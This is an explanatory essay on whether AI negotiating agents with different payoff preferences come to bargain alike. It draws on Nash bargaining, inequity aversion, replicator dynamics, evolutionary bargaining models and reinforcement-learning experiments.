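# Do AI negotiating agents with different preferences come to bargain alike?

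## What is a bargaining style, and what counts as convergence?

In automated negotiation, software agents bargain for people or firms over prices, delivery terms or shares of a joint gain. Some agents follow hand-written rules, others learn from practice, and many recent ones run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Agents in the same negotiation may have different preferences. One may count only its own payoff, while the other also gives weight to its counterpart's payoff or to an equal split. When such agents bargain many times and learn from the results, they may come to behave alike or settle into lasting differences, or one may learn to exploit the other's concessions.

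An agent's payoff preference is how it weighs its own payoff against the payoffs of others. Its bargaining style is the observable pattern in its opening demands, concessions, accepted offers, honesty, and reactions to the counterpart. Convergence here means that differences in style between agents shrink over time. This can happen even if their payoff preferences stay the same.

### One sale

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of language models as bargainers, uses the example of a one-kilogram bag of rice that the seller could sell on the open market for $1 and the buyer could buy there for $2. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. At any price in between, both gain, and their combined gain, called the surplus, is $1. The price p determines only how the surplus is divided, with the buyer gaining 2 − p and the seller gaining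 p − 1. If the talks fail, both return to the open market and gain nothing, and this pair of zero payoffs is called the disagreement point.

Where in that dollar should the price fall? Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational bargainers of equal skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences, and wrote down conditions that a reasonable agreement between them should meet. No other available agreement may be better for both. If the situation is symmetric, the gains must be equal. And if some options drop out that the two would not have chosen anyway, their choice must stay the same. Nash proved that only one agreement meets these conditions, the one that makes the product of the two gains, counted from the disagreement point, as large as possible. For the rice that product is

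(2 − p) × (p − 1).

The product of the two sides' gains is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 at $1.20, 0.24 at $1.40, and 0.25 at $1.50, and it falls at higher prices. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore $1.50, halfway between the reservation prices.

Nash's solution gives both bargainers the same money profit when they can pay each other and value money in proportion to its amount. When they can only barter, their gains can differ. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack trade things like a book, a bat and a pen, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 on his utility scale and Jack a gain of 5 on his. The solution also moves with the disagreement point. If a second buyer offers the seller $1.40, the seller's reservation price rises to $1.40 and the solution rises to $1.70, though neither party has become any tougher.

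Nash assumed equal skill, so his solution does not account for bargaining style. It serves as a benchmark, and observed prices can fall above or below it. A price that matches the benchmark does not reveal the bargainers' preferences, because two purely selfish bargainers who follow Nash's reasoning agree on $1.50, and so do two who care only about an equal split.

### Policies, self-play and cross-play

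In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher reward. For a negotiating agent, the natural reward is its profit on the deal. A designer can give the agent a different payoff preference by adding a term for the counterpart's profit.

The agent adjusts its policy, the rule that turns everything it has observed so far into its next action, or into probabilities over possible next actions. A rice seller's policy specifies the price it will ask after every possible sequence of bids. Most of those sequences never occur, so two agents can have different policies and still show an observer the same style.

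Self-play means training or testing an agent against copies of itself, or against partners that trained with it. Cross-play tests it with partners that trained separately. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, paired every model in a group with every other and arranged the scores in a grid, with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, subtract the average cross-play score from the average self-play score. A large gap means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their shared training. In bargaining, for example, two agents that trained together might treat an opening ask of $1.90 as a formality before they close at $1.50, while a separately trained partner might take the $1.90 seriously and walk away.

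Agents that differ only in their random seed can count as separately trained, at least in a cooperative game called Yokai and with one training method. Wolski and colleagues compared such agents with agents from different implementations of the same method, and the average scores were nearly equal, at 4.89 and 4.85 respectively.

Both of these works concern games in which all agents share one reward. Bargainers want different prices, so cross-play can fail in another way. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem between learning agents as a game with several stable and efficient outcomes over which the parties' preferences conflict. For example, two companies might train their negotiators separately and then let them meet. These agents can fail to agree even if each follows a defensible welfare function,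 a rule that ranks agreements by how good they are for all parties together.

### What an observer can record

*ChargingBoul* (2025), a paper on a negotiating program of the same name, lists the usual parts of such software: a bidding strategy, an acceptance strategy and a way of modelling the opponent. An observer sees these parts from outside as offers, acceptances and reactions.

The first part of a bargaining style is the opening demand, which can matter long after it is made. In simulated supply-chain negotiations between language models, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that final payment terms were strongly tied to the opening proposal when the buyer opened, and less strongly when the seller did. A record of opening demands should therefore include which side opened.

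Then there are concessions, which have a size and a timing. Suppose the rice buyer opens at $1 and would go to $2 by the deadline, and let t run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A classical formula puts the buyer's bid at time t at

1 + (2 − 1) × t^k.

With k = 1 the buyer concedes steadily. With k = 2 it has offered only $1.25 halfway through and makes most of its concessions near the end, which negotiation researchers call "boulware". With k = ½ it has already offered $1.71 halfway through, and researchers call it a "conceder".

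Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found one exponent too crude, because real bargainers may hold firm, give way in the middle and then hold firm again. They fit an S-shaped curve to each side's offers, with separate numbers for how far the side moves, how fast it moves and when. From the curve they compute a rigidity index meant to be near 1 when all the conceding happens in one short burst and near 0 when it is spread over the whole negotiation. (The paper elsewhere describes the same index as the fraction of turns without a concession, which is a different quantity, so its values need some caution.)

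Closing prices alone can hide differences in how models bargain, as their data show. They had small language models from 2024 and 2025 bargain in self-play over a house worth at least $225,000 to the seller and at most $235,000 to the buyer. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini both closed at a median of $225,000, but GPT-4.1-mini had a rigidity of 0.008 as buyer and 0.58 as seller, compared with 0.22 and 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

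The acceptance threshold is the worst offer an agent will take at a given moment. Early in a negotiation, a seller's threshold is usually above its reservation price, since a seller that would go as low as $1 may still refuse $1.30 in the hope of more. An observer sees only individual acceptances and refusals, and must infer the threshold from many of them.

Measuring honesty requires a judge who knows the facts, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues give a language model the full transcript and both parties' true reservation prices. The model scores honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for being helpful even against one's own interest. A matching scale for credulity runs from ignoring the counterpart's claims to trusting them fully.

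Reactions are the hardest part to measure, because each agent's behavior depends on the other's. A seller that concedes quickly may be soft, or it may have met an unusually tough buyer. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having 13 language-model agents bargain with the same simulated counterpart, whose reservation price, urgency and stance are hidden from the agent but known to the evaluator. Any difference in results then comes from the agent under test. The strongest models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much surplus they took, how they used the counterpart's cues and whether they followed the rules.

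The share of surplus an agent takes also needs to be split into two parts. Zhang and colleagues write it as the rate of agreement multiplied by the average share in the deals that close. An agent that always closes and takes 40 per cent scores 0.4, and so does one that takes 80 per cent but closes only half its deals, though a counterpart could easily tell the two apart.

### The same offer from different preferences

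The ultimatum game shows that bargaining style and preference can be only loosely related. A proposer offers a responder some part of $10. If the responder accepts, each keeps its part, and if it refuses, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer that expects this offers next to nothing. People rarely play this way. In the experiments collected in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999), 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent. Responders often refused low offers.

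Fehr and Schmidt explain this by inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. With two players, player i has the utility

U_i = x_i − α_i × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i × max(x_i − x_j, 0),

where x_i is its own payoff and x_j the other player's. The envy weight α is the cost of each dollar by which the player is behind. The guilt weight β is the cost of each dollar by which it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, below 1 and no larger than α, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. With both weights at zero the player is purely selfish.

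A responder with an envy weight of 1 is offered s dollars out of $10, where s is less than half the sum. The proposer would keep 10 − s, which puts the responder behind by 10 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − (10 − 2s), or 3s − 10, and refusing is worth zero because both get nothing. The responder therefore rejects any offer below a third of the sum, or about $3.33. An offer of $3, for example, would leave it $4 behind, for a utility of −1, so the responder refuses it. For an envy weight of α, the threshold as a share of the sum is α/(1 + 2α), which is a fifth when α is ⅓ and approaches a half as α grows.

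Now suppose the proposer is entirely selfish and knows the responder's envy weight. It offers $3.33, because the responder would reject anything lower and leave it with nothing. An observer who expects selfish agents to offer pennies will mistake this for generosity, but the same proposer would offer almost nothing to a responder with no envy. Proposers with different preferences can also make the same offer. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, every proposer with a guilt weight below one half makes the same offer to a given responder, so a weight of 0.4 can't be distinguished from a weight of zero. Above one half, the proposer offers $5. When a strict responder hides the difference between a selfish proposer and one with a high guilt weight, removing the right to refuse can reveal it, because the proposer with the high guilt weight still gives half and the selfish one gives nothing.

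Competition can make people with different preferences bargain in the same way. Fehr and Schmidt prove that when several proposers bid for one responder, who may accept the highest offer, at least two proposers will offer the whole sum, however much envy or guilt the players feel. No proposer can secure an equal outcome alone, and each would rather be the winner than a loser. In experiments in four countries, offers reached this level after about five or six rounds. The rules of the market made behaviour uniform there. The model does not require preferences to have changed, and it implies that the differences in behaviour should return in two-person bargaining.

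### Four places a population can end up

In a hypothetical market, a hundred agents trade rice, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller. Half are selfish and begin by demanding 80 cents of the $1 surplus. The other half value an equal split as well as their own gain, and begin by demanding 50 cents.

Convergence in the full sense means that all the agents adopt one style. For example, after enough deals, every agent might demand about 50 cents, concede at the same pace and refuse the same offers.

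Agents with different preferences may settle into complementary roles. The selfish agents demand 70 cents, the others learn to accept 30 from them, and they reach deals. Neither side gains by changing alone, because an agent that asked for more would lose the deal and one that asked for less would give money away. Their styles are at least as far apart as at the start. If the arrangement depends on one side's willingness to give way, it is also exploitation.

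Prices can stabilise while bargaining styles still differ. Rice might sell for $1.50 month after month, even though some sellers open at $1.95 and come down fast while others open at $1.55 and hardly move.

Finally, behaviour may keep cycling. When most agents are soft, hard bargaining does better, so it becomes common. Hard bargainers then meet one another, their deals collapse, and soft bargaining does better again. Replicator dynamics, the standard equations for a population in which more successful styles become more common, can produce such cycles.

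| Outcome | Prices over time | Differences in style | Effect of re-pairing the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One style | Steady | Shrink until only noise is left | Very little |
| Complementary roles | Steady within each kind of pairing | Persist or grow | Two hard bargainers deadlock |
| Stable prices, different styles | Steady | Persist | Prices stay about the same |
| Continued cycling | Rise and fall | May shrink and widen by turns | Depends on when it happens |

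Closing prices alone are not enough to tell these apart. The observer has to measure each agent's style at several dates, against the same fixed set of counterparts, with learning switched off so that the agents don't learn from the test. The observer should then compare the spread between agents with the spread of a single agent over repeated runs, because even agents with identical styles would vary that much. Pairing the agents with new partners distinguishes complementary roles from styles that happen to yield the same price. Detecting cycling requires a long record, because the average price might well be $1.50 and a snapshot at the right moment could look like convergence. A control group that learns only from fixed partners would also help, because agents can grow alike by solving the same problem, without influencing one another.

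Buyers should be compared with buyers and sellers with sellers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one language model to play both sides, and the resulting policy pushed prices down when it bought and up when it sold. Comparing its behavior as a buyer with its behavior as a seller would make this one policy look like two agents in complementary roles.

Average earnings are even weaker evidence. When the same authors had five models bargain in self-play, every model earned about half the surplus per agent. This result was nearly guaranteed, because a model playing itself collects both the buyer's and the seller's shares, which add up to the whole surplus whenever a deal closes, and at least 97.5 per cent of the deals closed. The honesty scores differed, from 1.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 to about 1.36 for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, though a gap of a quarter of a point depends considerably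 on the judge.

### Agents without memory

Those five models could not have converged through learning, however long the experiment ran. Each agent received a prompt with its role, the goods, the rules, its reservation price, and what it knew about the other side's, and it kept no memory of earlier negotiations. The model's weights and the prompt together determine the agent's policy, and finishing a deal changes neither. With the same counterpart and reservation prices, each outcome is therefore as likely in the thousandth negotiation as in the first, and any differences between deals are due to chance.

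An agent that carries nothing from one deal to the next can still respond within a negotiation. For example, it may soften its position in round four because the buyer moved in round three, and that reaction is part of its style. If two such agents bargain alike, they have done so from the beginning, perhaps because of similar training data or prompts. The same is true of a reinforcement learner once its developers freeze its policy, unless it keeps some record between deals.

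An agent can learn from its deals only if something carries over from one to the next. This can be the model's weights, if developers keep training it on the results of its deals. It can also be a history of past deals that the operator adds to each new prompt. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried something close to this in preliminary runs and found it too expensive to run on a large scale.

If the people who run a population of memoryless agents replace the worst earners with copies of the best, the mix of bargaining styles can change even though no agent has learned anything.

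## Does imitating successful bargainers lead a population to one style?

A population of agents changes in much the same way whether operators replace low earners with copies of high earners or the low earners imitate high earners on their own. One equation describes both processes. According to it, copying can lead a population to a single style or to a lasting split, depending on the initial mix of styles.

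### An equation for imitation

Suppose that each agent in a large population now and then compares its average earnings with those of another agent picked at random. If the other earns more, the agent adopts the other's style with a probability proportional to the gap. Let x_i be the share of agents with style i and π_i their average payoff. A switch between styles i and j requires one agent of each kind to meet, so the net flow towards i is proportional to x_i × x_j × (π_i − π_j). Adding up these flows over every style j gives

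dx_i/dt = x_i × (π_i − π̄),

where π̄ is the average payoff in the whole population. This is the replicator equation, which *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review, credits to Taylor and Jonker. A style spreads when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. A style that no agent uses can't appear, because its share stays at zero.

Every stable resting point of the equation is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. A Nash equilibrium is certain to be stable if any agent that changed alone would lose. A game may have several such equilibria, and then the starting shares determine which one the population reaches. The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction.

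### Demands of 4, 5 and 6

In the Nash demand game, two agents divide a sum by naming their demands at the same moment. Each receives its demand if the two fit within the sum, and both get nothing if they don't. Let the sum be 10 units and the possible demands 4, 5 and 6. An agent that demands 4 always gets it, since even 4 and 6 add up to 10. A demand of 5 succeeds against 4 and 5, and a demand of 6 succeeds only against 4. When x_4, x_5 and x_6 are the shares of the three demands, the average payoffs are

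π_4 = 4, π_5 = 5 × (1 − x_6), π_6 = 6 × x_4.

If everyone demands 5, each agent earns 5. An agent that switched to 4 would earn 4, and one that switched to 6 would earn nothing, so this state is stable.

The population can also settle into a stable mix in which two thirds of agents demand 4 and one third demand 6. Both demands then earn 4 on average, while a newcomer demanding 5 would earn only 3⅓. If the share demanding 6 rises, those agents meet each other more often and earn less, so the share falls back. If it drops, they earn more and it recovers. An average of 2 units per meeting, a fifth of the surplus, is lost in this mix. Four meetings in nine are between two agents demanding 4, who leave 2 units unclaimed, and one in nine is between two agents demanding 6, who lose all 10.

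A third state lies between these two, in which all three demands are present and all earn 4. This requires x_4 to be 2/3 and x_6 to be 1/5, which leaves 2/15 for the demand of 5. The population would stay there if undisturbed, but small changes move it away. The table shows what happens after one percentage point of the population switches from one demand to another.

| Switch | Demand 4 earns | Demand 5 earns | Demand 6 earns | Where the population ends |
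|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 6 | 4 | 3.95 | 4 | Mix of 4 and 6 |
| From 6 to 5 | 4 | 4.05 | 4 | Everyone demands 5 |
| From 5 to 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.06 | Mix of 4 and 6 |
| From 4 to 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.94 | Everyone demands 5 |
| From 4 to 6 | 4 | 3.95 | 3.94 | Mix of 4 and 6 |
| From 6 to 4 | 4 | 4.05 | 4.06 | Everyone demands 5 |

After the switch from 5 to 6, the extra 6s ruin some deals for the 5s, which then earn less than average and become rarer. As the 5s decline, the share of 4s rises a little. The 6s do well against 4s, so they multiply and hurt the 5s further, until no 5s are left. The opposite switch starts the same process in reverse. In the last row, the 6s earn the most at first, but their advantage fades as the 4s become rarer, and the 5s overtake them.

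A population that starts with a third of its agents demanding 4, a third demanding 5 and a third demanding 6 ends up with everyone demanding 5. The 6s do badly from the start because there are too few 4s for them to exploit, and once the 6s are rare, the 5s do better than the 4s.

Payoffs have so far meant money. If agents judge each style by their own preferences instead, the game can lead agents with different preferences to adopt different styles. In the mix of 4s and 6s, an agent with an envy weight of 1 and no guilt, in the terms of Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, prefers to demand 6, while a selfish agent is indifferent. Demanding 6 gives the envious agent an average of 4. Demanding 4 gives it an average of only 3⅓, because one time in three it meets a 6 and ends up 2 units behind, which lowers the value of that deal to 2. If a tenth of the population were envious, all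 of that tenth would settle on 6, and selfish agents would make up the rest of the third of the population that demands 6. But when everyone already demands 5, both kinds of agent prefer to keep doing so, which means the same mix of preferences can go with one style or two.

### Which division lasts longest?

The replicator equation has no randomness, so a population that reaches the wasteful mix stays in it. Young (1993), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining*, allowed for mistakes and asked which division would survive them. His agents belong to two populations, such as buyers and sellers. When a buyer and a seller meet, each looks at a random sample of past demands from the other side and makes the demand that would have done best against that sample, rather than copying other agents. Occasionally an agent makes a different demand by mistake.

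Suppose that sellers have always taken 70 cents of a $1 surplus and buyers 30, and that demands move in steps of ten cents. Without mistakes this convention continues forever, because each side does best by repeating the demand that fits its records. Now suppose some buyers ask for 40 by mistake. A seller that finds such demands in a fraction e of its sample expects 70 × (1 − e) cents if it insists on 70, and 60 for certain if it gives way, so it gives way once e exceeds one seventh. If sellers ask for 80 by mistake, buyers hold out until e exceeds one third. The sellers give way more easily because ten cents is a smaller part of their share. At an even split, both sides hold out until e exceeds one fifth, and at any unequal split the side with the larger share gives way at a lower fraction than that.

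Young proved that as mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at the division that is hardest to dislodge, which theorists call stochastically stable. If both sides draw equally large samples, that division is the Nash bargaining solution. Young's agents reach it with a few records and without knowing the other side's preferences, whereas Nash assumed perfectly informed bargainers. A side that draws larger samples gets more than the Nash solution would give it, because it takes more mistakes to mislead it.

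Patience has a similar effect. Robles (2010), in *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, made payoffs in the model shrink with delay and found that an agent's discount factor, the weight it gives to later payoffs, acts as its bargaining weight in the final division. Cleverness matters less in Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, where agents predict the other side's reply and respond to the prediction. This helps them in some cases, but if everyone is equally informed about the past, the long-run division is still the Nash solution.

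The kind of mistake matters more. In a related model of contracts, *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* compares agents that err at random with agents that make an error less often the more they would lose by it. It also compares agents that err in any direction with agents that err only in their own favour. Errors in one's own favour lead to the Nash solution if the size of the loss doesn't affect how often they happen, and to equal gains if errors that lose more are rarer. These two divisions can differ widely, as in Nash's barter example, where the Nash solution gives Bill and Jack very unequal gains. A learning agent's equivalent of a mistake is exploration, in which it occasionally tries an action that does not look best, and designers choose how their agents explore.

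Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, also let the rules for responding to past demands compete. In his model, only the state where everyone demands half survived the arrival of any new rule. A population can reach that state with several rules in use, as long as they all produce the same demand, so its members may bargain alike while following different rules.

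### Tags and classes

Results about the very long run are of little use if a population takes too long to get there. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, used simulations to estimate how long it takes. Their agents demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie. Each agent remembers what its last few opponents demanded and usually makes the demand that would win it the largest share on average against those demands, but with a small probability it picks a demand at random.

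In one run with 100 agents and a memory of ten encounters, nearly everyone was demanding half after 80 periods, or about 80 bargains per agent. Another run, from a different start, fell into what the authors call a fractious state, where agents demand either 30 or 70 and hardly ever 50. An agent that has met only these two demands has no reason to try 50, since 70 succeeds just as often and yields more. The agents received about a quarter of a pie on average, half what an equal split would have given them, and the state lasted for more than a billion periods. This state resembles the mix of 4s and 6s, except that individual agents keep moving between the two demands as their memories change.

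The wait for equal division grows exponentially with memory and with population size. Ten agents with a memory of 13 encounters, making random demands a tenth of the time, took over 100,000 periods on average to leave the fractious state. With a memory of 18, they took about a million. Axtell and his co-authors point out that no one in a human society bargains that often. Software agents might, but with larger populations or longer memories the wait would soon be too long for them as well.

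The authors then gave every agent a visible tag, light or dark, unrelated to its abilities or its claim. Agents kept separate memories for opponents of each kind. In one run with 50 agents of each kind, after 225 periods both groups had learned to share equally among themselves, but dark agents demanded 70 from light agents, who asked for only 30. Neither side could gain by deviating. A light agent that asked a dark one for half would get nothing, because dark agents expected light ones to give way. In another run, the dark agents shared equally among themselves and took 70 from the light agents, who were also in conflict with each other.

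Within a single group, a 70:30 convention is impossible because two identical agents have no way to decide who gets the 70. A tag, meaning a visible difference between agents, gives them a way to decide. In a lecture on the evolution of unfairness, O'Connor (2025) describes tags as symmetry breakers that allow unequal rules to be efficient. Nothing is wasted when one group always demands 70 and the other always demands 30. Among agents with different payoff preferences, any visible difference, such as the name of the developer, could serve as a tag and lead to an unequal convention, even if it has nothing to do with how the agents value payoffs.

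In the very long run, equal division between the groups is again the stochastically stable outcome. But even with ten agents of each kind, the move from classes to equality was too rare to study systematically.

It is less clear how often classes arise, because the original paper shows individual runs and does not count outcomes. Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, rebuilt the model with reinforcement learners and reached a different conclusion. His agents ignore what their opponents demanded and keep a running score for each of their own demands. After every deal, all scores shrink by 5 per cent, and the agent adds its profit to the score of the demand it made. The probability of choosing demand j is proportional to exp(βJ_j), where J_j is its score and β determines how strongly the agent favours high scores. When one tagged group started with a bias towards demanding 70,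 it went on to take 70 from the other group indefinitely. This never happened from random starting points without a bias. Weisbuch takes this to mean that learning can strengthen and preserve discrimination but does not create it.

The two models differ in what agents remember and how they explore, so we can't tell from them whether classes would arise among other kinds of learner. In both models, though, classes last once they exist.

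Weisbuch's learners can also get stuck in a single style that is bad for everyone. In some runs without tags, all agents demanded 30, leaving 40 per cent of every pie unclaimed. Any one of them could have demanded 50 or even 70 and got it. But an agent that always receives 0.3 builds up a score of 6 for that demand, while its other scores fade towards zero. With β at 2, the odds of trying any one of the other demands are then about 1 in 160,000. These agents converged in the full sense, but only because they stopped exploring too early.

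### Responders that never learn to accept

Unlike the demand game, the ultimatum game is asymmetric. Its textbook outcome for selfish players is a minimal offer to a responder that would accept anything. Theorists call this the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each move in it must be sensible even in situations that never come up, which rules out a plan to refuse money.

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) found that selfish learners need not reach the subgame-perfect offer. In its model, proposers and responders divided a pie of 40 units. Each proposer had an offer from 1 to 40, and each responder had a lowest acceptable offer in the same range. Both populations followed the replicator equation, which the paper justifies with a model of learning based on aspiration levels. It also cites several other learning models that lead to the same equation. Starting from an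 even spread of offers and thresholds, the proposers settled on an offer of 9, a little over a fifth of the pie, whereas the subgame-perfect offer is 1.

This happens because proposers learn faster than responders. At first, responders often refuse low offers, and a proposer whose offer is refused loses nearly the whole pie, so proposers quickly abandon low offers. A responder that refuses 2 units out of 40 loses only those 2 units, so the pressure to become less demanding is weak. It weakens further as low offers disappear, because a responder that would refuse 2 loses nothing if no one offers 2. As a result, enough responders keep high thresholds to make low offers unprofitable.

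This result would be fragile if a few stray low offers could wear down the high thresholds. The authors therefore let a small share of agents in each population misread the game and choose at random. When 1 per cent of proposers and 0.1 per cent of responders did so, the usual offer fell to 3. With the two rates swapped, it was 9. The outcome depends on which population makes more errors, because stray low offers work against demanding responders, while responders who choose at random keep reintroducing high thresholds.

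Gale and his co-authors expect more errors from responders, because agents should pay less attention when less is at stake, and responders who face low offers have little at stake. When they built this into the model, the offer was 9 for all 16 combinations of settings they tried. They warn against reading much into the exact number, which changes with the kinds of error responders make. They also expect the population to reach the subgame-perfect outcome eventually, in what they call the ultralong run, but think this takes too long to matter for experiments.

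These responders refuse low offers even though they have no envy, so refusals alone are not evidence of a concern for fairness. (People may also refuse in order to build a reputation for toughness, which the model leaves out.) Nearly all proposers ended up making the same offer, but the responders' thresholds remained spread out between 1 and 9. Every responder accepts an offer of 9, so an observer of the deals could not tell them apart without testing offers below 9.

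### Small samples and stubborn conflict

Imitators in the replicator equation respond to average payoffs across the whole population. Real agents often know only a few past deals, and *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2022) showed that this can reverse the prediction. In its example, house buyers and sellers can either insist on a good price (hawks) or settle for a worse one (doves). Two doves get 1 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 1 + g and the dove gets 1 − g, where g is between 0 and 1. Two hawks get nothing, because their talks are likely to fail.

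If agents can behave differently as buyers than as sellers, the replicator equation leads from almost any starting point to a population in which all buyers are hawks and all sellers are doves, or the other way round. The same holds for every process in which the action with the higher payoff always becomes more common. Trade then always takes place, and one side gets most of the surplus.

Now suppose that each new agent looks at the actions of k agents from the other side and chooses the best response to them, which is to be a hawk if the share of hawks in its sample is below g. Let g be 0.78, and let half of the new agents look at one opponent and the other half at four. At the start, nearly all buyers are hawks and nearly all sellers are doves.

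A new seller that sees one dove among four buyers counts 75 per cent hawks, which is below the 78 per cent threshold, so it becomes a hawk. A new seller that looks at only one buyer also becomes a hawk if that buyer is a dove. If a small fraction ε of buyers are dovish, half of the new sellers become hawks at a rate of about 4ε and the other half at a rate of ε, an average of 2.5ε. A buyer that sees one hawk among four sellers does not back down, but a buyer that looks at a single seller and finds a hawk becomes a dove. A fraction ε of hawkish sellers therefore turns 0.5ε of the new buyers into doves. The product of the two factors, 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, is greater than 1, so deviations grow and the roles of hawkish buyer and dovish seller break down.

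In this example, both populations settle at about 62 per cent hawks, so two hawks face each other in 38 per cent of meetings. Buyers and sellers do equally well on average, and both do worse than if they had all been doves. The agents fight because they have seen too little of the other side, not because they are irrational or spiteful.

The result requires that enough agents look at only one opponent, that others look at a few more, and that g is not too close to one half. If every agent looks at the same number of opponents, and at least two, the populations return to complementary roles from almost any start. The result holds under broader conditions when agents compare the payoffs of a few earlier hawks and doves on their own side, which is closer to imitation. Conflict can then last even if all agents have equally small samples.

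Experiments with people have so far supported the older prediction. Arigapudi and colleagues cite two in which participants saw the exact current payoff of each action. In both, one population became hawks and the other doves. They predict that conflict would persist if participants saw only what their own opponents did, but neither experiment tested this.

### A simulation of negotiation habits

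All of these models reduce bargaining to a single demand, offer or threshold. *Evolution with Reinforcement Learning in Negotiation* (Zou, Zhan and Shao, 2014) simulates agents that take turns making offers and concede over time. Buyers and sellers have randomly drawn reservation prices, the buyer opens, and delay reduces the value of a deal. Each agent can follow one of three concession patterns: "frugal", which concedes the least, "cool-headed", which concedes more, and "anxious", which concedes the most.

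An agent begins with random probabilities for the three patterns. After each round of negotiations, it scores each pattern by a weighted average of its past payoffs (weight w) and its latest payoffs (weight 1 − w). It then raises the probability of patterns that scored above its own average and lowers that of the others. This is a version of the replicator equation applied within a single agent. Agents affect each other's learning because their payoffs depend on how their counterparts have learned to concede, but they do not copy each other.

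Zou and colleagues report that the agents form "steady negotiation habits", meaning that each agent ends up using one pattern all the time. When w was 0.9, most agents became cool-headed, but some became frugal and others anxious, and these minorities remained. All the agents counted only their own payoffs, so the remaining differences in style cannot come from different payoff preferences.

Some of this consistency comes from the agents' design. A probability always changes by at least one percentage point, and once a pattern's probability reaches zero, the agent stops trying it permanently. An agent that has bad luck with the cool-headed pattern early on could therefore never use it again. Having agents randomly retry abandoned patterns, as in the model of Axtell and colleagues, would show whether the minorities are stable.

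Memory also affected which style became most common. When w fell below about 0.4, agents judged a pattern mainly by its latest results, and more of them became frugal, learning to concede less. At around 0.2, the frugal pattern was the most common one as long as delay reduced payoffs only slightly. Joint payoffs were lower and negotiations took longer than among agents with longer memories. Simulated buyers and sellers also developed somewhat different mixes of habits. The authors suspect this is because the buyer always made the first offer, the only built-in difference between the two sides.

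## Do reinforcement learners with different preferences come to bargain alike?

The traders in Zou and colleagues' simulation all had the same goal, their own profit, but formed different habits. Other experimenters gave reinforcement learners different preferences or different starting strategies and let them learn from one another. Learners that differed only in their starting strategy often gave it up, while those with different preferences mostly kept different styles, even after hundreds of thousands of games together.

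In three of these experiments, agents negotiate by making offers that the other side can accept or refuse. In the other three, groups gather apples or berries. Nobody makes an offer, but the players can gain together and disagree about who should bear the burden or get the most, so these experiments show what happens to different preferences when agents learn side by side.

### Ultimatum players with different starting points

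The oldest of the six experiments is an ultimatum game over 10 units, which de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008), in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, ran with populations of 10 to 10,000 agents. Each agent has a single number between 0 and 10. It offers that amount as proposer and accepts that amount or more as responder. There are three types of agent:

- "Rational" learners start with numbers scattered around 0.01.
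- "Human" learners start around 4.5, close to what people offer.
- Fixed agents always offer 4.5, refuse anything less and never learn.

The two kinds of learner differ only in their starting styles. Both follow the same learning rule and count only their own payoff, so the experiment tests whether those styles last. It does not test what happens to learners with different preferences.

A learner's number is the mean μ of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In each game the learner tries both μ and a random draw x from the curve, and compares the payoffs β(μ) and β(x). It then changes the mean by

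λ × (β(x) − β(μ))/σ × (x − μ)/σ,

where the learning rate λ is 0.02. The mean moves towards x if x earned more and away from it if x earned less. The curve tends to narrow over time, so the agent explores less and less. The authors also keep the first fraction between −1 and 1, so that one refusal can't throw the mean far off.

Suppose a proposer with a mean of 4.3 and a σ of 0.3 meets a fixed agent and draws 4.6. The fixed agent refuses 4.3 but accepts 4.6, which leaves the proposer 5.4. The first fraction is 18 before the limit reduces it to 1, and the second is also 1, so the mean rises by 0.02 to 4.32. If the partner refuses both numbers, the payoffs don't indicate which way to move the mean, so an extra rule makes proposers offer more and responders accept smaller offers.

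Without fixed agents, half of the population started near 0.01 and half near 4.5, and the average fell to about 0.01. De Jong and colleagues call this an artefact of the learning rule, although it resembles the textbook solution for selfish players, because two such learners that try to match each other tend to pull each other down. Gale and colleagues' responders, who learned by a different rule, kept their thresholds well above the minimum. The outcome for selfish learners therefore depends a good deal on how they learn.

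The paper treats a population as converged once its average stays nearly constant for the rest of the run, with a standard deviation of at most 0.001. This measures whether the average has settled, not how much the agents differ from one another. In one setting with 200 agents, half of them fixed, the average settled at 4.17 after about 1,355 games per agent. The fixed half stayed at 4.5, so the learners must have averaged about 3.8. In the final test, responders refused 30 per cent of offers.

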